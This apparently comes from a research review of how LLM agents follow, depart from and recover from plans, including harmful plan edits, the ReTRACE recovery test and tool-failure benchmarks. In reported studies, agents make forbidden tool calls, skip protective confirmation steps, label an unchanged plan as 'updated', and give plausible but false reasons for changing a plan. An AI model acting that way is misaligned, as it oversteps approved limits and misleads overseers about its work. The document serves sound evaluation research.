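### Why success is a weak sign of plan use

An agent can succeed without using its plan if it already knows a workable routine or can see what to do next, and it can fail by following a bad plan. A plan can also change what the agent does without changing the result. In *The Default Trap*, for example, switching priorities changed the agent's first lookup but barely affected success.

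Models differ even in whether they comply more when they succeed or when they fail. In Liu and colleagues' bug-repair runs with the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in runs that fixed the bug. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in runs that failed, though that difference could be chance. It tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so difficulty could have both raised its compliance and lowered its success.

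How good a plan looks doesn't predict success very well either. When a judge model scored the household plans without seeing the runs, the correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success was never stronger than 0.181, so the scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek-V4's search plans scored lower than its step-by-step plans (2.53 against 2.84 out of 3) but led to far more successes.

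### When should an agent depart from its plan?

Compliance with a plan is a safeguard for the person who approved it, because the plan may contain a step that protects someone, such as asking a customer to confirm before cancelling an order. An agent that skips this step may still get the right result. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a run as a clean success only if the agent completes the task without making a forbidden tool call. Across eight models, an average of 33.7% of runs per task were clean successes. For 86% of tasks, at least one run was a clean success, so most tasks could be completed without a forbidden call.

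Checking the result afterwards is a poor replacement for this safeguard. Zhang and colleagues used a model to review finished customer-service conversations. It rejected 61% of the failed runs and 17% of the successful ones. But by then the agent might already have issued a refund or cancelled an order, which the rejection didn't reverse.

The opposing view is that a plan is only a guess about what the agent will find, so a capable agent should override it when the guess is wrong. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared a web agent that wrote its full plan in advance with one that didn't. The agent with the full plan matched a human's steps 58% of the time and took about 20 steps per task, while the other matched them 82% of the time and took about 15. The study suggests that the planner couldn't foresee what the pages would contain, so it prepared for either the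 worst case or the best. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that compliance with a plan should be monitored rather than maximised, since some of their agents did well by adapting the plan.

These views conflict less if the plan's author marks which steps are mandatory. LivePlan makes roughly this distinction: it blocks submissions that haven't been validated, but only advises an agent that has spent a long time reading files. An agent could then choose how to find a bug but would still have to test the patch.

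Another approach is to allow departures only through an explicit revision. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a judge model scores an agent against its revised plan if replanning was necessary, so a justified change doesn't count as a violation. However, an agent could drop a protective step from its revised plan and then comply with that plan perfectly. If someone approved the original plan, a revision would need approval too, at least when it removes a mandatory step.

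## Do agents replan and recover after a bad plan edit?

Agents can often recover when something goes wrong, but most studies of recovery disrupt a tool, a booking or a computer's state and leave the plan's text unchanged. These studies therefore give only indirect evidence about what happens after a harmful plan edit.

### Four courses after a harmful edit

Suppose the hotel agent has the ratings but no prices. Its plan is to get all four prices, choose the best-rated hotel under 210, get that hotel's address and write the reminder. Hotel South has the highest rating but costs 240, and Hotel North has the next highest rating and costs 180. The experimenter replaces the agent's plan with one to get Hotel South's address, get its price and write a reminder to book it.

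| Course | First call | Second call | Later calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the edit before acting | All four prices | North's address | Reminder for North |
| Follows the edit, then repairs the damage | South's address | South's price | Other prices, North's address, reminder for North |
| Follows the edit and fails | South's address | South's price | Reminder for South |
| Never uses the edited plan | All four prices | North's address | Reminder for North |

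South's price is the first informative observation, meaning the first result that shows the edited plan is wrong. An agent that recovers and an agent that fails make the same calls until they receive that price. An agent that leaves the edited plan before then either detected a problem in the plan itself or wasn't using the plan.

The tool calls can't distinguish those two possibilities, since the first and last rows are identical. If the agent doesn't comment on the edit, the experimenter can fork the run again and make a harmless edit at the same point, such as changing the plan to get all four addresses before the prices. If the agent usually follows the harmless edit but not the harmful one, it probably rejects harmful edits. If it ignores both, it probably isn't using the plan. This is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it can't show what happened in any one run.

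The second and third rows can mislead too. An agent with no plan might look up the top-rated hotel's address first, see the price and switch to another hotel, which would look like following a bad edit and then repairing it. It might also overlook the limit and fail, even though no edit caused the mistake. The no-plan branch shows how often each happens by default.

An edit can also remove the evidence that would expose it. If the new plan skipped checking South's price, an agent that followed it would write the wrong reminder without seeing the 240. That run would show that the agent followed a bad plan, but not that it was unable to recover from one. Experimenters should record when the agent first sees evidence that could expose the edit, especially since the biased plans described earlier became harder to reverse once they had lasted through a round of feedback.

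### Driving an agent off course

Repairing the damage may mean undoing something. If the agent had already written the reminder for Hotel South, adding one for Hotel North would leave two reminders in the calendar. Bang and colleagues built a test called ReTRACE to measure whether agents that operate a desktop computer can get back to an earlier, working state. The procedure is:

1. An agent completes a task in a run that also succeeds each time the researchers repeat its actions, three times in all.
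2. They choose a point in the run as the target state and bring the computer to it.
3. The same model, now with instructions to go wrong, drives the run off course. This takes one or two actions in the short tests and up to five in the long ones.
4. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
5. The researchers replay the rest of the original successful run from wherever the agent ended up. The agent has recovered if the replay completes the task and the screen before the replay closely matched the target.

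Replaying the remaining actions can catch hidden changes that a screenshot misses, like the one to the configuration file mentioned earlier. If the old actions still finish the task, the agent has probably restored whatever those actions depend on. The screenshot checks for visible differences. When the two checks disagreed, requiring both to pass matched human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the screenshot alone and 38.8% for the replay alone.

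In the unprompted condition, the agent continued with its original task. The table shows how often it restored the target state on OSWorld, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps (%) | Up to 4 steps (%) | Up to 5 steps (%) | Up to 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
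| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

In the instructed condition, Bang and colleagues told the agent to return to the target state and showed it a screenshot of that state. Agents recovered more often with these instructions than unprompted, by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tasks. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to recover but seldom use it. The gains were largest for the general-purpose models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) and smaller for the two models trained to operate computers. Even with instructions, EvoCUA-32B's recovery rate stayed below 5% in short OSWorld tests under four different settings.

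ReTRACE can count an agent as failing to recover even after it has corrected its mistake. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on, and after ten steps it may be well past the target state, so the screen no longer matches. The low unprompted rates therefore don't show that agents usually failed their tasks after going wrong. This scoring could also explain why the three general-purpose models scored worse when they had more steps. The instructed agents were shown the target state as well as told to recover, so the gap between the instructed and unprompted rates combines the effects of both.

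The benefit for whole tasks was small. The researchers added a detector that triggered an instructed recovery when it found an error, then ran each agent twice on OSWorld. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS. Most of these changes are within the variation between runs. Some agents also misread the state they had returned to. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled to look for Times New Roman as though the font menu were still open.

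ReTRACE changes actions and the computer's state but never edits a plan. Each test begins after the harmful action, so it can help distinguish agents that repair damage from agents that don't, but it can't show whether an agent would have followed a bad plan. An agent could recover well because it ignores plans and works from the screen.

### When a planned tool stops working

A broken tool gives the agent a much clearer reason to replan. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 300 partly completed tasks in which an important tool had just returned an error. They added another tool that could do the same job and asked for the next action. The table shows the three main responses for five of the models.

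| Model | Switched to the substitute (%) | Did something else with another tool (%) | Tried the same tool again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 |

Sun and colleagues treat switching to the substitute as the best response. Switching is a good sign of recovery, but they scored only one action, so the agent could still have failed later. The other responses aren't always mistakes, since retrying makes sense if the error might be temporary, and a different tool might also lead to a correct answer.

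Recovery is probably harder after a bad plan edit than in the tool-failure cases, where the model could see from the error that something was wrong and a suitable replacement was available. When the edited hotel plan sends the agent to get Hotel South's address, the tool returns the correct address without an error. The experiments with false tool results suggested that agents tend to notice an obvious failure more often than a plausible but misleading result.

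### How much of the plan to change

An agent that recovers can change one step or write a whole new plan. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three methods on travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable:

- Full replanning used a language model to extract the requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. It made no attempt to keep the old one.
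- Hierarchical repair stored the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaced the part around the failed step and moved up to a larger part if that didn't work.
- Local editing had a language model add, replace or delete individual items.

Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 125 had no solution. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of these were solvable. In the results below, the two methods that need a language model use Gemini 3.8 Flash. Recognizing an impossible case counts as a success, and the changes are averaged over successful repairs.

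| Method | Disruptions | Success (%) | Changes to the itinerary | Original items kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | One | 97.0 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Hierarchical repair | One | 96.8 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Local editing | One | 87.8 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Full replanning | Two or three | 93.0 | 9.1 | 57 |
| Hierarchical repair | Two or three | 89.0 | 2.2 | 87 |
| Local editing | Two or three | 67.0 | 2.1 | 86 |

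With one disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one success in 500, but full replanning made more than six times as many changes. On the 346 cases that both methods repaired, full replanning averaged 6.8 changes and hierarchical repair averaged 1.0, so the gap wasn't due to the methods succeeding on different cases.

Full replanning had a small advantage when several things went wrong together. Local editing was least successful with three disruptions, repairing 19 of 50 itineraries. Hierarchical repair was usually fast but ran out of time in 12 of the 200 cases. The methods differed in their search limits and in the feedback they received, so Yuan and colleagues can't attribute the results to the amount of replanning alone.

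These figures suggest that the number of tool calls that change after a plan edit can depend on how the replanner works, as well as on how closely the executor follows the plan. Suppose an edit makes one booking impossible and the agent responds by replacing seven. All seven changes are part of the edit's total effect, but six of them may come from how the replanner works. With a replanner that makes small repairs, the same edit would have a much smaller effect, even if the executor followed the plan just as closely.

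### Which steps survive when the goal changes

Agents face a related problem when the user changes the goal partway through a task. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) treats the finished steps as a hierarchy in which some results depend on others, and asks which results the agent should keep, patch or discard.

In one example, the agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and rating, in that order. If the user says "also check the reviews", all three results remain valid and the agent adds a step. If the user no longer wants anything fancy, the agent drops the rating filter and adjusts the planned ranking. If the user wants to be near the airport instead, both filters' results are out of date, because the rating filter was applied to hotels in the old location.

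A model that judges each step separately can easily miss that last consequence. The rule for ratings hasn't changed, so the rating step looks fine on its own. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own constraint can always avoid stale results without rerunning steps unnecessarily. The proof uses two cases where the step looks identical, but the result it depends on is valid in one and stale in the other. Any such rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

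Chowdhury asks the model once what kind of change the user made, then has software trace the consequences through the recorded dependencies. On 1,080 travel-planning cases, when given the correct classification, the software cut the average cost by 43%, from 119 for a complete restart to 68, and every answer was correct. Keeping every old result gave wrong answers in a third of cases. When GPT-4o made the decisions, judging each step separately achieved 44% of the possible savings, while classifying the change once achieved 90% in a test with 300 reworded requests.

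The method requires a complete record of which steps depend on which, and discarding a result doesn't undo an email or a payment. Chowdhury also generated the requests instead of collecting them from users. Still, an agent recovering from a bad plan edit faces a similar question about which earlier results to keep. In the hotel run, after the agent discovers South's price, it can still use the ratings but no longer needs South's address.

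A user who changes the goal also changes what counts as success, so an agent that abandons its old steps is doing what the user asked. After a plan edit, the user's request stays the same, and the agent has to decide whether the new plan or the request should take priority.

Another of Chowdhury's tests suggests that old messages can make it harder for an agent to change course. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept their earlier work and full message history passed 11% of the time, the same as after a restart. When a short list of finished and remaining work replaced the history, 52% passed. This fits the earlier evidence that a record of past decisions can keep an agent on its old course, although the shorter context and the clear list of remaining work could also have helped.

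### When is it right to give up a plan?

Researchers studied this question long before language-model agents existed. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which tend to carry on with their plans, with cautious ones, which stop more often to reconsider. Cautious agents are more likely to notice when a plan no longer works, but they spend more time deciding.

Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina (2006) added the idea of plan stability, meaning how close a new plan stays to the old one. They argued that stability matters because people and other agents may rely on the original plan. In one set of their experiments, repairing a plan changed 8.9% of its first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

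Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, combines these concerns in a mathematical model. The model starts with how far damage spreads. If each action is equally likely to break, the average number of actions that the agent has to recheck is:

```
α = 1 + R/n

n = number of remaining actions
R = number of pairs in which the second action depends
    on the first, directly or through other actions
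```

In a six-step serial plan, every step depends on all the steps before it. Five steps depend on the first, four on the second, and so on:

```
R = 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15
α = 1 + 15/6 = 3.5
```

One broken step therefore puts 3.5 steps in question on average, including itself. If the same six steps formed two independent chains of three, R would be 6 and the average would be 2. If no step depended on another, the average would be 1. The actual number varies widely, since breaking the first step of the serial plan affects all six steps and breaking the last affects only one.

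This is a worst case, because a good substitute for the broken step may leave the later steps intact. It also assumes that the break occurs at a random step, whereas an experimenter chooses which step to edit. Editing the first step of a serial plan should cause a larger disturbance than editing the last, even if the agent follows its plan equally well in both cases.

The model then compares three options, where d is the share of the remaining plan that is in question:

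```
Repair  = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·D_R(d)
Replan  = V − c_P − σ·D_P
Abandon = W
```

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing costs c_R and changes D_R planned actions, while replanning costs c_P and changes D_P. The stability price, σ, is what each changed action costs the people or agents who rely on the plan. W is the value of the alternative to continuing, such as asking the user what to do.

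Repair becomes less valuable as the damage deepens, while the values of replanning and abandoning the goal stay the same. The best policy is therefore usually to repair shallow damage and to replan or abandon the goal once the damage passes some threshold. If the penalty for departing from the original plan is high enough, repair beats replanning however deep the damage is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best available plan is worth 20 and asking the user is worth 8. A repair has a penalty of 1, changes one action and gives a plan worth 4 less than the best one. Making a new plan has a penalty of 2 and changes four actions.

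| Stability price | Repair | Replan | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Replanning is best if nobody minds the changes, but repair is best once the penalty for each change is more than 1. If every hotel were over the limit, the best available plan might be worth only 5, and the agent should ask the user.

As replanning takes fewer resources, an agent that doesn't penalize changes to its plan will have reason to write a new one after almost every disturbance, so a single edit, harmful or not, would seldom last long. Tewari shows that when revisions carry a large penalty, it can be best to continue with a somewhat damaged plan that the agent would never choose if it were starting over. An agent that keeps a slightly worse plan may therefore have noticed the problem and still be making a sensible choice.

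The model is useful for setting out the choice, but it is weak evidence about how agents behave. Tewari proved the results and checked them by computer but didn't test any agents, and compared the model with the findings of Fox and Yuan and their colleagues only in broad terms. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of Tewari's investments. The people running an agent also have to choose the stability price, and a different choice can reverse the model's recommendation.

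Agents don't reliably recognize when no plan will work. Sun and colleagues also gave models tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5 refused 75% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% and the smallest Qwen model 2%. The models did better when the instructions contradicted each other, refusing 60% to 80% of the time. In the travel study, the full replanner recognized all 125 impossible cases with Gemini but only 68% with DeepSeek. An agent that keeps trying after a bad plan edit may look persistent when it should stop and ask.

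### Using the replanner's stated reason

A replanner's output often includes a reason for changing the plan, which can help distinguish the four courses. If the output says "Hotel South costs 240, which is over the limit" just after the price lookup, the agent probably followed the edit and then repaired the plan. If the output says before any lookup that the plan doesn't compare prices, the agent has read the edited plan and rejected it. If the reason is "The address tool failed", the cause may be unrelated to the edit.

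The Goal-Plan-Action framework in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* includes instructions for judging such explanations. A judge model uses the tool results and errors that came before the new plan to identify what triggered the change, then decides whether the change was justified and whether the new plan addresses the problem. The last check is useful because an agent can label a plan as updated without changing it. In one run, the agent's "updated" plan was identical to the original even though two steps had failed.

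The judge can still accept a plausible but false explanation. A replanner may cite the latest price as its reason for changing hotels, even if the model would have dropped the edited plan at any price. It may also cite a tool error when the edit had sent the agent to the wrong tool. The judge sees only one run, so it can check whether the reason fits the record but not whether the plan would have stayed the same without that trigger.

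The judge also scores plans less reliably than other parts of an agent's work. On the test set, it found 71% of the plan errors that people had marked, but there were only 14 of these. Of the problems it flagged in plans, 37% matched a marked error, which is probably too low a figure because people had missed some real errors. The judge's agreement with itself over five runs was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.81 after the researchers used software to improve its instructions.

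Forking the run tests the stated reason more directly. The experimenter can save the run just before South's price arrives, then return 240 in one branch and 190 in the other. If the replanner drops Hotel South only when the price is 240, the price triggered the change. If it drops Hotel South in both branches, the higher price wasn't necessary for the change.
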